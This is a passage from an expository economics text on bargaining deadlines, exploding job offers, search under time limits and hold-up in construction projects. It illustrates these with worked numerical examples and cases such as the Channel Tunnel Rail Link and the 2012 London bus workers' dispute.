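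The table shows the results of Damiano and colleagues' formulas for this example. The third column shows how often the firms adopt the good standard when one exists.

| Deadline | What a firm with a poor standard does | Good standard adopted | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Insists on its own | 50% | $1.07 million |
| 1 week | Insists throughout | 50% | $0.97 million |
| 2 weeks | May give in early, then deadlock | 64% | $1.07 million |
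| 3 weeks | May give in early, sometimes gives in at the end | 77% | $1.16 million |
| 4.7 weeks | May give in early, otherwise gives in at the end | 100% | $1.33 million |
| 7 weeks | May give in early, otherwise gives in at the end | 100% | $1.32 million |
| None | Gives in gradually | 100% | $1.32 million |

A one-week limit is worse than deciding immediately, because the firms wait and then toss the coin anyway. Extending a two-week limit helps, since it gives firms with poor standards more time to give in. Extending the limit beyond 4.7 weeks hurts, because those firms would have given in at the deadline without the extra time.

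The best length is the shortest one that ensures a good standard always wins. If γ₀ is the starting value of γ, κ is the weekly cost of delay, β is the private benefit of a firm's own standard, and γ* is the 50% threshold, it equals

(β/κ)(γ*/2 + ln((1 − γ*)/(1 − γ₀))).

The second term in the brackets gives the 2.2 weeks that γ takes to fall from 60% to 50%. The first gives 2.5 weeks of stalling, which occurs because a firm that waits until the end can still win the coin toss if both standards are poor and both firms give in together. At γ = 50%, this chance is worth $250,000, the cost of 2.5 weeks of delay. If the deadline came sooner, waiting for a certain surrender at the end would be too attractive. The firms would stop conceding earlier, while each still thought the other was probably bluffing, and so would not give in at the end.

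The best deadline is longer when delay does less harm or when each side cares more about its own proposal. It also gets longer as γ₀ rises, up to a point. If γ₀ is 50% or less, the firms should decide immediately, because a firm with a poor standard gives in at once. If γ₀ is above about 75% in this example, they should toss the coin immediately, because learning the truth would take too long.

Damiano and colleagues note that Virginia required couples to live apart for a year before divorcing if they disagreed about a child's custody or support, but only six months if they didn't. The difference fits the idea that greater conflict calls for more time, though legislators may have had other reasons.

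In the example, setting the deadline too late costs much less than setting it too early. Each firm loses only about $10,000 if the limit is seven weeks instead of 4.7, but about $170,000 if it is three weeks. People who are unsure about the right length should probably choose a longer one, at least when the cost of delay is as low as it is here.

Firms do worse when the end is random. If the coin toss comes without warning, after five weeks on average, each firm expects $1.15 million, less than with no deadline. The toss often comes before a firm with a poor standard has given in, and the firm has no known final moment at which it would give in. Damiano and colleagues show that a constant risk of a sudden end can never beat both an immediate coin toss and no deadline.

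### Deadlines that may move

These results hold only if the parties stick to the date. Damiano and colleagues assume that nobody can end the talks early or extend them, and they acknowledge that real negotiators might renegotiate either commitment. If the two firms have stalled until the last day of a seven-week limit, extending it by a week only makes them stall for another week, which costs each firm $100,000.

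When everyone expects an extension, a last-minute demand is no longer an ultimatum. Suppose Ann wins the coin toss in what should be the last round of Ståhl's game, and that if Bob refuses her offer, the parties get another round with probability e. A new toss then decides who proposes, and the same chance of an extension applies. Before that toss, each expects half of the surplus, so Bob refuses anything below eδ/2.

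With δ = 0.9, Ann can demand everything if the date is firm, 78% if the chance of an extension is 50%, and only 55% if an extension is certain. A demand for 60% succeeds unless that chance is above 89%, but a demand for 80% fails once it is above 44%. A likely extension leaves Ann in much the same position as someone bargaining far from a deadline with a small risk of breakdown.

A proposer who waits for a deadline that everyone expects to move can do even worse if she cannot lower her offer after a refusal. In the reverse ultimatum game of Gneezy and colleagues, she is in much the same position as a proposer with no deadline, who should in theory keep only a single token.

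As long as the two sides agree on how likely an extension is, they still settle at once in this example, and the chance of an extension affects only the division. If they disagree, they may lose the deal. Suppose Ann puts the chance at 25% and Bob puts it at 75%. By the same formula, she offers 0.11, thinking it is enough, but he wants at least 0.34. He refuses, and if the date turns out to be firm, both get nothing.

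Bargainers who set their own deadline have particular trouble making it believable. If Ann threatens to stop bargaining at her deadline and Bob still refuses her offer, both would gain by talking for another day, so she would not want to carry out the threat. A court date or the expiry of a loan offer is more convincing if neither side can change it.

Ann can still make her own deadline credible if some people in her position would leave. In Ozyurt's model, a take-it-or-leave-it offer combines a threat to concede nothing more with a threat to leave, and a flexible bargainer can imitate people who would carry out both. Suppose Ann demands 0.60 and says she will leave on Friday. If Bob refuses and she stays, he learns that she was bluffing and might get 0.60 himself. If he thinks she will leave with probability q, refusing is worth 0.60(1 − q) to him. This is less than the 0.40 she is offering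 him if q is above one third.

If Ann didn't threaten to leave, Bob could keep waiting and lose only some interest. This helps explain why the power to set a deadline is valuable in Ozyurt's model. But if Ann agrees to an extension on Friday, Bob has little reason to believe the next date she names.

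## Timing an offer to someone who is still searching

In the models so far, any alternatives that Ann and Bob had were available from the start. But job candidates and house buyers often find new opportunities while they consider an offer, so whoever makes the offer is competing with opportunities that do not exist yet. Few of these opportunities last, and the search often has to end by some date.

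Suppose Bob needs a job by the end of the month, and four employers will make him offers, one at a time. He learns what a job is worth to him only when the offer comes, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. He cannot go back to an offer he has refused, and if he refuses all four, he gets nothing.

With only one offer to come, Bob will take it whatever it is, so he expects 0.50. With two to come, he should accept the next one only if it is worth more than 0.50. Half the time it is, and it is then worth 0.75 on average. Otherwise he moves on and expects 0.50, so altogether he expects 0.625. If v(n) is what he expects with n offers to come, the same reasoning gives

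v(n) = (1 + v(n − 1)²)/2.

A searcher's reservation value is what he expects to get by continuing to search, since he has no reason to accept a job worth less. It falls as his chances run out, even though the jobs get no worse.

Now Ann, a fifth employer, wants to hire Bob for a job that is worth 0.65 to him. She makes him an unexpected exploding offer, which he must answer at once. Real employers sometimes make such offers. *Acceptance Deadlines and Job Offer Design* (Li and Zhao, 2024) cites a 1994 finding that some judges made clerkship offers that expired when the phone call ended.

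| Offers still to come | Bob's reservation value | Chance he is still free | Chance Ann hires him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 22% | 22% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

With two offers to come, Bob would accept 0.65, but he is still free only if the first offer was worth less than 0.70 and the second less than 0.63. If Ann waits for one more offer to pass, her chance of finding him free halves. Her best time to make an offer is as soon as he would accept it. Any further delay only helps her competitors, whereas an ultimatum between two people with no alternatives is strongest at the last possible moment.

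If Ann can improve the job at her own expense, she may not want to wait. An offer of 0.74 on the first day would be enough to hire Bob for certain. If he is worth 1 to her, that leaves her 0.26, while waiting and then offering 0.63 earns her 0.16 on average. If he is worth 0.80, waiting is slightly better, earning her 0.08 on average instead of 0.06.

### Offers that make people choosier

Ann could also make her offer of 0.65 on the first day and leave it open until the end of the search. Bob would then have something to fall back on and would turn down more of the other offers. Zorc and Tsetlin (2016), in *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives*, call this effect acceptance deterrence. Bob would refuse a first rival offer worth less than 0.78, instead of 0.70. But he would also see all four rival offers, and the chance that he would accept none of them is only 27%.

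A shorter expiry works better. If Ann's offer expires when two rival offers are still to come, she hires Bob 46% of the time, slightly more often than if she surprises him with an offer at that point. But if Bob could foresee the later offer, he would be just as choosy while waiting for it as he would be while holding the early one, and she would still hire him 46% of the time. Waiting would also leave her free to hire someone better.

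The main reason to wait before making an offer, and then allow little time to answer it, is that the other person is still searching. Zorc and Tsetlin study a proposer and a responder who are both searching, where the responder anticipates what the proposer will do. They find that exploding offers are best when the responder's prospects follow the same pattern throughout. This still holds if his chances of a very good alternative decline, as long as the middling alternatives stay the same. If both sides can search forever with unchanging prospects and they bargain over the terms, they should settle immediately, because the responder's reservation value then never falls.

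The advice changes when a very good alternative may come late. In one example, a deal is worth $130 each to Ann and Bob. Bob has a 90% chance of finding an alternative worth $200 in the first of two periods, and a 10% chance of finding one worth $1,000 in the second. Ann has a 20% chance of finding a $200 alternative in the first period and no chance of finding one in the second.

If Ann waits until the first period is over, Bob has usually taken the $200, and she expects $50.40. If she makes an offer at the start that lasts to the end, Bob should refuse the $200, because with her $130 to fall back on, he expects $217 from holding out for the $1,000. Ann gives up her own search but gets her $130 nine times out of ten, an average of $117. Bob gains too, because he would have expected $192.40 without her early offer.

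The lasting offer can also be cheaper. If Ann and Bob can divide the same $260 in any way, an exploding offer on the first day must give Bob $190, which leaves her $70. A lasting offer of $111 is just enough to make him pass up the $200, and it earns her $134 on average.

As another exception, Zorc and Tsetlin recommend longer deadlines when each side learns immediately if the other has taken an alternative. Ann can then resume her own search as soon as Bob is gone. But if she also hears about a rival offer before Bob accepts it, and has time to respond, she doesn't need to commit early. Darden School of Business' *The Mathematics Behind Exploding Offers* gives the hiring of assistant professors as an example of such a market. In the market for MBA graduates, by contrast, industries recruit at different times of the year and a longer deadline may be better.

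In the $130 example, the chance to respond raises Ann's average from $117 to $134.64. She searches for herself first. If she finds nothing and Bob has a $200 offer, she counters with an offer that lasts to the end. If he has no offer, she makes an exploding one. Almost all of her gain comes from waiting, since replacing the exploding offer with a lasting one would cost her only $1.04. Zorc and Tsetlin nevertheless count this result in favor of exploding offers.

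In practice, Ann might also wait because an ultimatum on the first day is hard to believe. *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline* (Zorc and Tsetlin, INSEAD Knowledge) warns that an early offer can show eagerness and encourage the other side to hold out for more. It recommends the shortest deadline that people in the field would find acceptable, preferably with a reason, such as a project that must start on time.

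A tactic that helps one employer may not help if every employer uses it. Armstrong and Zhou (2013), in *Search Deterrence*, find that a single seller usually profits from making it harder for customers to look elsewhere and come back, but that sellers can all end up worse off if they all do it.

### When refused offers remain available

In *Exploding Offers*, Lippman and Mamer (2012) consider a buyer with a fixed price and a seller who must sell by a certain date but can return to earlier bids. They ask whether an exploding offer or a lasting one gives the buyer a better chance of buying, and conclude that "almost anything can occur".

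A change to Bob's example shows why. If he can return to any earlier offer, he loses nothing by waiting, so a lasting offer from Ann no longer leads him to give anything up. He waits until the end and takes the best job. An exploding offer forces him to choose before then, but he may refuse it.

| Worth of Ann's job to Bob | Lasting offer succeeds | Exploding offer succeeds | Best time for the exploding offer |
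|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 18% | 16% | One rival offer to come |
| 0.75 | 32% | 40% | Two to come |
| 0.81 | 43% | 100% | Four to come |

Before Bob has seen any of the four offers, he expects the best of them to be worth 0.80, so he accepts 0.81 immediately. He would accept 0.65 only near the end of his search, and only if the earlier offers had been poor.

The table leaves out exploding offers made after the last rival offer, which do exactly as well as lasting ones. An employer who can choose any moment to make an offer therefore never needs a lasting one here. This agrees with Zorc and Tsetlin, who favor exploding offers when searchers can go back. Lippman and Mamer's buyer cannot choose the moment, so a lasting offer is sometimes better for him.

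### Alternatives the employer cannot see

In Li and Zhao's model, the employer does not know how good its first-choice candidate's other prospects are, and its second-choice candidate may also disappear. The first-choice candidate is hoping for one particular rival offer. He knows what it would be worth, but not whether or when it will come.

Suppose Ann's job is worth 0.40 to the candidate. The rival offer has a 50% chance of ever coming, takes four weeks on average if it does, and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. If Ann makes an exploding offer, he accepts as long as half the value of the rival job is no more than 0.40, so she hires him 80% of the time and loses him only if the rival job is worth more than 0.80.

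With more time, the candidate becomes less hopeful as the days pass without news. After about 11 days, he puts the chance of a rival offer at 40%, so he would accept Ann's job even if he had been hoping for one worth 1. An 11-day deadline raises her chance of hiring him to 90%. She now often hires candidates with excellent prospects, but she loses some with middling prospects, who would have accepted under pressure but instead receive the rival offer while they wait.

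The longer deadline also gives the second-choice candidate time to leave. If he too leaves after four weeks on average, an exploding offer is better for Ann than an 11-day deadline only if she values him more than about 86% as much as her first choice.

Intermediate deadlines make sense only if candidates promptly decline offers they won't accept. In this example, if candidates hold such offers until they expire, Ann should choose one extreme or the other. If they decline at once and her second choice is worth 90% as much as her first, Li and Zhao's formula gives a deadline of three and a half days, but even then she gains very little compared with an exploding offer.

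Li and Zhao also find that employers should let candidates ask for more time. By the deadline, Ann may have learned that her second choice is no longer available, in which case she loses nothing by giving her first choice more time. The possibility of an extension weakened her in Ståhl's game because it gave Bob another chance to make an offer, but here he can only accept or refuse.

If Ann can also vary the pay, her best plan may be to offer a bonus for accepting early. Candidates with poor prospects elsewhere take the bonus, while those with better prospects give it up for more time to search. If her second-choice candidate is sure to remain available, Ann should pay the bonus only for an immediate acceptance. If he may leave, she can reduce it gradually. Some law firms have paid signing bonuses only to people who accepted well before the deadline, and some consulting firms have reduced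 theirs every week.

### Bidders who raise their offers

Researchers rarely see a searcher's reservation value, because most people never reveal what they would have accepted. Online auctions are an exception, since a losing bid shows roughly how much the bidder was willing to pay. Coey, Larsen and Platt (2020), in *Discounts and Deadlines in Consumer Search*, followed eBay bidders from one auction to the next. These bidders could also buy the same goods at any time for a fixed price, which was higher on average.

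The data cover about a million sales of 3,663 new products between October 2013 and September 2014. Bidders who lost and tried again raised their bids by an average of 2.0% of the fixed price in each new auction, or about $2 on a $100 item. In 40% of auctions, the winner was the bidder who had been bidding for the product the longest. If time spent searching made no difference, that figure would be about 8%.

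Bids also rose among people who entered the same total number of auctions, so the rise is not simply due to low bidders giving up. Coey and colleagues found the same rise among people who had already taken part in at least 50 auctions. These people should have had less to learn about how strong the competition is, which makes learning a less likely explanation. After repeated losses, bidders also turned to auctions with faster shipping, which suggests that they were running out of time.

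The eBay records do not include anyone's deadline. In a separate survey of 1,210 consumers, 65% said they would have been willing to pay more later if they had not bought when they did. But 46% had wanted the item as soon as possible, which does not fit a patient search up to a fixed date.

Bob's reservation value falls only because he has fewer chances left. In Coey and colleagues' model, buyers must also be impatient for their bids to start below the full price. Impatient buyers bid less at first because they prefer not to pay long before they need the item. If buyers were perfectly patient, they would compete until no discount remained and bid the full price from the start.

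A seller who waits for buyers to become desperate faces the same problem as Ann, because buyers who are ready to pay full price soon leave the market. Of the losing bidders who later bought at a fixed price on eBay, 52% did so within a day of their last failed bid.

### What pressure costs afterwards

These models end when someone accepts, but an employer also needs the new employee to work hard and stay. INSEAD Knowledge describes a game in which Neil Bearden, Ilia Tsetlin and Nelson Lau tested exploding offers with 102 MBA students. If a candidate accepted the employer's offer, each side got €80. The candidate also had a 50% chance of a rival offer worth €200. An exploding offer required an answer before the candidate knew whether the rival offer would come, while an extended offer let the candidate wait to find out. Candidates who accepted then had to add €40 to the employer's payoff or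 subtract €40 from it, at no cost to themselves.

They punished 55% of employers who had made exploding offers and 10% of those who had made extended ones. In a second study with more ordinary participants, the figures were 39% and 6%. Only 32% of the MBA students accepted an exploding offer, unsurprisingly, since refusing it was worth €100 on average. If everyone with an extended offer accepted it whenever the rival offer did not come, employers would earn about €56 on average from extended offers and €24 from exploding ones.

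The game probably exaggerates the resentment. Candidates had to change the employer's payoff, and they lost nothing by punishing the employer, whereas a new employee who slacks off risks missing a promotion. The difference between the two kinds of offer is harder to dismiss, because the same rules applied to both.

Pressure can also produce worse matches. Experiments by Harris Sondak and Max Bazerman found that exploding offers reduced the efficiency of matching by 8% to 13%, according to Government Executive's *It's Time to Eliminate Exploding Job Offers* (2014), an open letter by an organizational psychologist. The letter also passes on advice that candidates can resist by accepting on a reasonable condition that takes time to settle, such as a spouse finding work in the same city.

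People hired under pressure may leave early even if they feel no resentment. If Bob accepts Ann's offer of 0.65 but keeps looking, and two rival offers are still to come, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will be better. An exploding offer ends his search only if he feels bound by his acceptance.

The Darden article reports that people hired this way tend to be unmotivated and leave soon, but *The effect of job offer timing on offer acceptance, performance, and turnover* (2010) found more reassuring results for quick offers. Among 3,012 candidates at one large company, those who received offers sooner after the interview were more likely to accept, and those who accepted performed as well and stayed as long as people hired after slower offers. The study measured how quickly the company made offers, not how long candidates had to answer, so it supports making an offer promptly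 but does not show that a short deadline is harmless.

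## Demands made while a project is under way

Bob's reservation value fell during his job search because he had fewer offers to come, but the amount an owner will pay can rise during a project because she has already paid most of her costs.

Suppose Ann is building a workshop that will be worth 100 to her when it is finished and nothing before then. Building it takes eight steps costing 10 each, for a total of 80. Only Bob, an engineer, understands the design, and every step requires his work. His normal pay is part of the 80, and he could earn the same elsewhere. At some point he demands an extra 30 and says he will quit unless he gets it.

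If Bob demands 30 before the project starts, the demand fails, because Ann expects a profit of only 20 and would rather not build than lose 10. With two steps left, she has spent 60. This is a sunk cost, which she cannot recover whatever she does next, so it does not affect her decision. Spending another 20 will get her a workshop worth 100, so the surplus still at stake is 80. She would lose 10 on the project as a whole if she paid Bob, compared with 60 if she refused and he left.

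Economists call this hold-up: demanding better terms after the other side has sunk costs that depend on the deal.

| Steps finished | Cost still to pay | Surplus at stake | Ultimatum for 30 | Bob's extra pay if they split the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | fails | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | passes | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | passes | 30 |
| 6 | 20 | 80 | passes | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 90 | passes | 45 |
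| 8 | 0 | none | fails | 0 |

If Bob can make a believable ultimatum, he can get 30 quite early. If Ann can reply with offers of her own, as in Rubinstein's game, and the two are equally patient, he gets about half the surplus and must wait until four steps are finished. Either way, he has the most bargaining power just before the last step and none after it.

Ann should be careful about when she pays. If she pays Bob 30 with two steps left, that money is also sunk, and he can make a second demand before the last step, when 90 is at stake. If she instead promises to pay the 30 on completion, he loses it if he leaves, so the 30 counts towards whatever he could get later.

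### The cost and time of a replacement

Now suppose that Ann can hire another engineer for an extra 25 without delay. She will never pay Bob more than an extra 25, so his demand for 30 fails at every date, though a smaller demand may succeed. Like any outside option, the replacement has no effect while bargaining with Bob costs Ann less than 25. This is the case until three steps are finished, when half of the surplus reaches 25. After that, Bob's extra pay stays at 25 instead of rising to 45.

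A replacement also takes time. If a new engineer needs two months to learn the design and each month of delay costs Ann 5, replacing Bob costs 35 in total, so Ann is again better off accepting his demand for 30. If the project has a fixed deadline, a new engineer who would miss it is no use at any price. Ann may therefore have good alternatives a year before the deadline and none in the last month, even if just as many engineers are available for hire.

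### When the owner foresees the demand

If Ann expects to pay Bob half of the 80 at stake when two steps are left, she expects to lose 20 overall (100 − 80 − 40). She therefore never starts, and Bob gets nothing extra. Both would gain from signing a binding contract beforehand, for example one that gave each half of the original 20.

Ann therefore builds the workshop only if she does not foresee the demand, in which case Bob takes a larger share. A replacement costing 25 would stop Bob from demanding 30, but if Ann foresaw that he could still ask for 25, she would not build, because she would lose 5. The replacement would have to cost less than 20 for her to go ahead.

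Some careful owners will face late demands that they knew were possible. If Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob will take 40, she still expects an average profit of 8 and should go ahead. In this example, she starts whenever she puts the chance below one half.

### The first theories of hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) gave one of the first full accounts in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, which examined why companies buy their suppliers. An asset designed for one customer earns more with that customer than anywhere else. Once the asset exists, the customer can try to take the difference, which they call an appropriable quasi-rent. They argued that as assets become more specialized, contracts that prevent this become more expensive, and at some point it is cheaper for one company to own both sides. Klein (1988), in *Vertical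 Integration as Organizational Ownership*, described the same danger as the "hold-up" potential of investments made for one partner.

A company can't buy its workforce the way it can buy a supplier. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) examines an employer that invests in machines and then bargains with a union over wages. The shareholders pay for the machines but must share the returns with the workers, so each machine in effect costs them more than its price.

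Suppose that spending K on machines brings in 2√K. With no union, the shareholders do best to spend 1, which brings in 2. If a union can take a share μ of the income after the machines are in place, the shareholders spend only (1 − μ)², and the union gets 2μ(1 − μ).

| Union's share of the income | Shareholders invest | Union gets | Shareholders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
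| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Once the union's power exceeds one half, any further increase reduces what it gets, because its larger share no longer makes up for the machines the firm doesn't buy. Grout shows in general that above some critical level of power, a union would be better off weaker. This project still goes ahead, unlike Ann's all-or-nothing project, but it is too small.

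### Bargaining between investments

In Grout's model, investment ends before bargaining begins. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (2004), Yeon-Koo Che and József Sákovics let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms. They found that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties are patient enough.

To see why, suppose the basic version of a different workshop costs Ann 20 and is worth 100, and better equipment costs another 20 and raises the value to 130. If she has to finish investing before Bob takes half the value, the basic version leaves her 30 and the better one only 25. She builds the basic one, although the better equipment would add more value than it costs.

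If Ann can keep investing during the talks, Bob may refuse to settle for half of 100. He expects her to add the equipment before the next round, when he can get half of 130, or 65. Ann then gains nothing by holding the equipment back. She can either give him nearly 65 now, out of a workshop worth only 100, or buy the equipment after all, so she does best to buy it at the start.

This depends on what Bob expects. If he thought Ann would never add the equipment, he would accept 50, and she would indeed not add it. Ann's share must also cover her entire cost. In the better workshop, her half of 130 is 65, which is more than her cost of 40. In the original project, her half of 100 is 50, which is less than her cost of 80, so bargaining during the project would still not make it worthwhile for her. Che and Sákovics weaken the claim that sharing the surplus always discourages investment, but an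 investor who cannot recover her costs will still not invest.

### Small steps and staged payment

In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) start from a more extreme case. A seller invests in something that only the buyer can use, no court can verify the investment, and the buyer can enjoy the benefit without paying. If payment is due at the end, the buyer pays nothing, so the seller invests nothing.

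They then divide the investment into instalments. The seller invests a little, the buyer repays exactly that amount, and the seller invests a little more. If either fails to do their part, the other stops for good. After each instalment, there is also some chance that the relationship ends for outside reasons.

In their numerical example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, so the best investment is 1, which yields a surplus of 1. The chance of a breakdown after each instalment is 10%. By their formula, the first five instalments are 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. A buyer who keeps the first instalment without paying gains 0.90, which equals the surplus he would expect from the whole relationship if he always repaid, so he is just willing to pay. As the breakdown risk approaches zero, the expected surplus approaches the full 1.

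The instalments have to shrink because the only penalty for not paying is the loss of future investment, and less of that remains after each one. There also cannot be a last instalment that both sides can foresee. The buyer would not pay for it, so the seller would not make it, and the one before would become the last. Nothing would get built, by the same backward induction as in Ståhl's game.

Pitchford and Snyder see a similar arrangement in American public procurement. Under "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contracts, a party can end the process after each stage. Governments have used these contracts for work ranging from passenger rail in Atlanta to housing renovation in Baltimore. Ordinary staged payment works for the same reason. If Ann pays Bob's fees in advance, he can stop work and keep them, and if all the fees are due at the end, she can refuse to pay once she no longer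 needs him. If she pays step by step, neither can lose more than one step's fee to the other.

However, staging does not protect Ann from Bob's demand for 30, because her six finished steps are worth nothing without the last two. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, each instalment is useful by itself. Suppose Ann's project were eight separate sheds, each costing 10 and worth 12.5. Bob could then threaten only the next shed, on which the surplus is 2.5. If he took half of that every time, he would get 10 in total, and Ann would keep 10 and go ahead. Staging therefore works better for housing renovation than for a tunnel.

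Staged finance can also work through collateral. In an earlier model of venture capital, which Pitchford and Snyder contrast with their own result, an entrepreneur may threaten to abandon the investor's project. The investor's position improves as the company acquires assets he could seize, so the instalments eventually grow.

### Builders who renegotiate

In public works, the party asking for more during a project is often the one building it. Danau and Vinella (2019), in *Under/Over-Investment and Early Renegotiation in Public-Private Partnerships*, cite findings that such partnerships often renegotiate during construction, mostly in the private firm's favor. They explain that a hold-up is most likely in mid-construction because the firm is then closest to having a monopoly and delay puts pressure on the government.

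In their model, replacing the builder raises the cost of completion by a fixed percentage. This changes when Bob can demand the most. Suppose hiring a new engineer would double the remaining cost of Ann's project. Replacing Bob would then cost an extra 80 at the start, but only 20 with two steps left. The most Ann would pay him is the smaller of this extra cost and the surplus at stake. That maximum rises from 20 at the start to 50 after three steps, then falls back to 20 with two steps left. His demand for 30 now works in the middle of the project but fails near the end, when so little work remains that replacing him adds little to the cost.

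A firm building a project can also influence how hard it is to replace. Danau and Vinella find that a firm expecting to renegotiate may invest too little or too much at the start, depending on how costly it would be to replace. The government can often prevent this by offering a contract the firm will not want to reopen. But if the firm will have private information about running costs, such a contract can be so expensive that the government prefers to renegotiate.

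### The Channel Tunnel Rail Link

In February 1996, the British government hired London & Continental Railways (LCR), a consortium that included Bechtel and Virgin, to build a high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel and run the British part of the Eurostar train service. According to the National Audit Office's *The Channel Tunnel Rail Link* (2001), LCR asked for £1,730 million in grants, about £400 million less than its rival, and planned to raise the rest from investors based on Eurostar's future revenue. LCR forecast 9.5 million passengers for 1996–97, but Eurostar carried only 5.1 million.

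In January 1998, close to insolvency, LCR asked for another £1,200 million in grants. The government refused and gave it 30 days to find another solution. Otherwise, Railway Gazette reported, the trains, land and buildings would return to public ownership. In June the two sides agreed on a new deal, with no material increase in grants. Instead, the government guaranteed most of the private funding and promised LCR loans if it ran out of cash. Railtrack, which owned the national rail network, agreed to manage and buy the first of two sections. In return, the government shortened LCR's concession from 999 years to 90 and secured 35% of its pre-tax cash flow after 2021.

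Construction did not begin until October 1998, so no one had yet sunk the main cost of the line, although people often discuss this case as a hold-up. LCR's bargaining power came from the difficulty and expense of replacing it. The government expected a new contract to take two years, during which homes near the route would remain hard to sell, and it doubted that many companies would bid. It had also agreed to support LCR's £430 million of early bank loans, and it estimated that taking Eurostar back would cost a net £300 million. A new competition might have saved up to £200 million, but only if rivals had come forward. LCR's warning was also believable because the company was running out of money.

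The original contract gave the government some protection, since it would pay no grants until 68% of the construction was complete. But its support for the bank loans exposed it to losses from the beginning, which undid much of this protection.

Railtrack later demanded better terms for exercising its option to buy the second section, but did not get them. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Channel Tunnel Rail Link* (2005), LCR instead paid Bechtel and a group of insurers £87 million to bear £315 million of the first £600 million of any cost overruns. The government thought this expensive, but it was substantially cheaper than meeting Railtrack's demand. Railtrack did not take up the option in 2001 and left the project the next year. Work on the first section was already well advanced, but this did not strengthen Railtrack's position because others could bear the risk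 of the second.

LCR did not get the extra grants it requested, but its request looks less like a failure given what the government's guarantee of its debt later cost taxpayers. The government did not expect to have to pay when it gave the guarantee, according to the National Audit Office (2012). A report by members of Parliament later found that over-optimistic forecasts had left taxpayers "saddled with £4.8 billion of debt", according to The Independent.

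### London's buses before the 2012 Olympics

A union can time a demand for when somebody else's project most needs its members. The London Olympics were due to open on 27 July 2012, and Transport for London, the city's transport authority, expected three million extra journeys a day. Unite, the bus workers' union, wanted £500 for every bus worker. According to the Socialist Party, it first made the claim in September 2011 and got no reply.

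Eurofound's *Bus drivers strike over Olympic payments* (2012) describes a dispute over bus drivers' pay as the London Games approached. In a ballot announced on 9 June, 94% voted to strike, on a turnout of 38%. The Olympic Delivery Authority, the public body preparing the Games, then offered £8.3 million, but only for workers at depots whose routes the Games would affect. On 22 June, staff at 17 bus companies went on strike for a day, while four other companies used court injunctions to stop the action. Transport for London objected that a general payment would cost £12 million "for no additional work".

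Unite next called strikes for 5 and 24 July, the second three days before the opening (Hoscik, 2012, *Bus workers announce new strike dates*). Just before 5 July, Transport for London also offered a share of any extra fare revenue (Transport for London, *TfL offers to share any additional bus revenue from London 2012 Games*). On 17 July, ten days before the opening, 71% of voting workers accepted £27.50 for each shift worked during the Games. This came to about £577 for most of them (Jones, 2012, *Bus drivers accept Games cash offer*).

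A claim that had got nowhere ten months earlier eventually brought most workers more than £500 each, though as a payment per shift rather than a lump sum for everyone. Nobody could have replaced thousands of bus drivers in a few weeks. Transport for London's *TfL welcomes resolution of Unite bus workers pay dispute* also confirms that the £8.3 million came from the Olympic authority, not the bus companies. The demand worked partly because it reached the authority, which had far more to lose than the employers.

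The deadline alone cannot explain the result, because some rail workers got equally good terms without waiting for it. London Underground drivers secured a £500 lump sum and other payments in September 2011, the month Unite made its claim. Some commentators said the rail bonuses were payments for not striking, which the unions denied. Rail strikes were fairly common, whereas London had not had a city-wide bus strike since 1982. The bus workers may have needed to strike once before anyone believed they would strike during the Games.

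A similar dispute in 2026 ended without a strike. ABC News' *Stadium workers near LA reach tentative deal* (2026) reported that about 2,000 food-service workers at SoFi Stadium near Los Angeles voted to authorize a strike after talks stalled, then reached a tentative deal three days before the stadium's first World Cup match. The union said it had won every major issue, including higher wages and protection against subcontracting. According to Xinhua's *U.S. SoFi Stadium workers reach deal to avert strike* (2026), the contract was to run until April 2028, shortly before the Los Angeles Olympics. Unlike the bus workers' bonus, which ended with the Games, a contract that expires just before the next big event lets a union bargain again at a favorable time.

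### Why late demands fail

Railtrack's demand failed because there was a cheaper replacement. A penalty for leaving can defeat a demand even when there is no such replacement. Suppose Ann's contract makes Bob pay her 40 if he leaves. With two steps left, finishing is worth 80 more to the two of them than stopping, but without a deal Bob would lose 40. If each gets their disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus, Bob's extra pay is −40 + 40 = 0. In this example, a penalty of half the surplus is therefore enough to keep Bob from gaining by demanding more, as long as he can pay it. Such a penalty would not have deterred LCR, which was nearly insolvent and whose shareholders had put in only £60 million.

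Bob may also want to work for Ann again. If she would otherwise hire him every year, each job earns him 10 more than he could make elsewhere, and his discount factor is 0.9 a year, her future business is worth 90 to him today. He would lose by giving that up for a single payment of 40. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth exactly 40, and he has no reason to hold back. A contractor who is about to retire or leave the market has less to lose, much like the buyer who knows that an instalment is the last.

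Some owners refuse on principle. If Bob demands 30 with two steps left, Ann would still get 50 of the 80 at stake, a division most people would accept in an ultimatum game. But she may compare the deal with her original plan, under which she would have made 20 overall instead of losing 10. She might then abandon the workshop out of anger, even though paying would leave her 50 better off than stopping.

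An owner with many projects may also refuse as a matter of policy, because paying one contractor encourages others to make demands. The British government preferred to guarantee LCR's bonds rather than lend it the money directly, partly because it did not want other developers to think it would take on their financing risk. It accepted about £80 million in extra borrowing costs for this and other advantages.

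## Projects that need the consent of several parties

When Bob asked Ann for more money halfway through her workshop, the money she had already spent was sunk and gave her no protection. Payments to other people can also become sunk. A developer who needs several plots of land usually buys them one at a time, and each purchase strengthens the bargaining position of the owners who have not yet sold.

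Suppose Ann needs land from three owners for a project worth 100, and the land has no other use. She visits the owners in a fixed order and pays each one when they sign. At each meeting, she and the owner split the remaining gain equally, as two patient bargainers would in Rubinstein's game.

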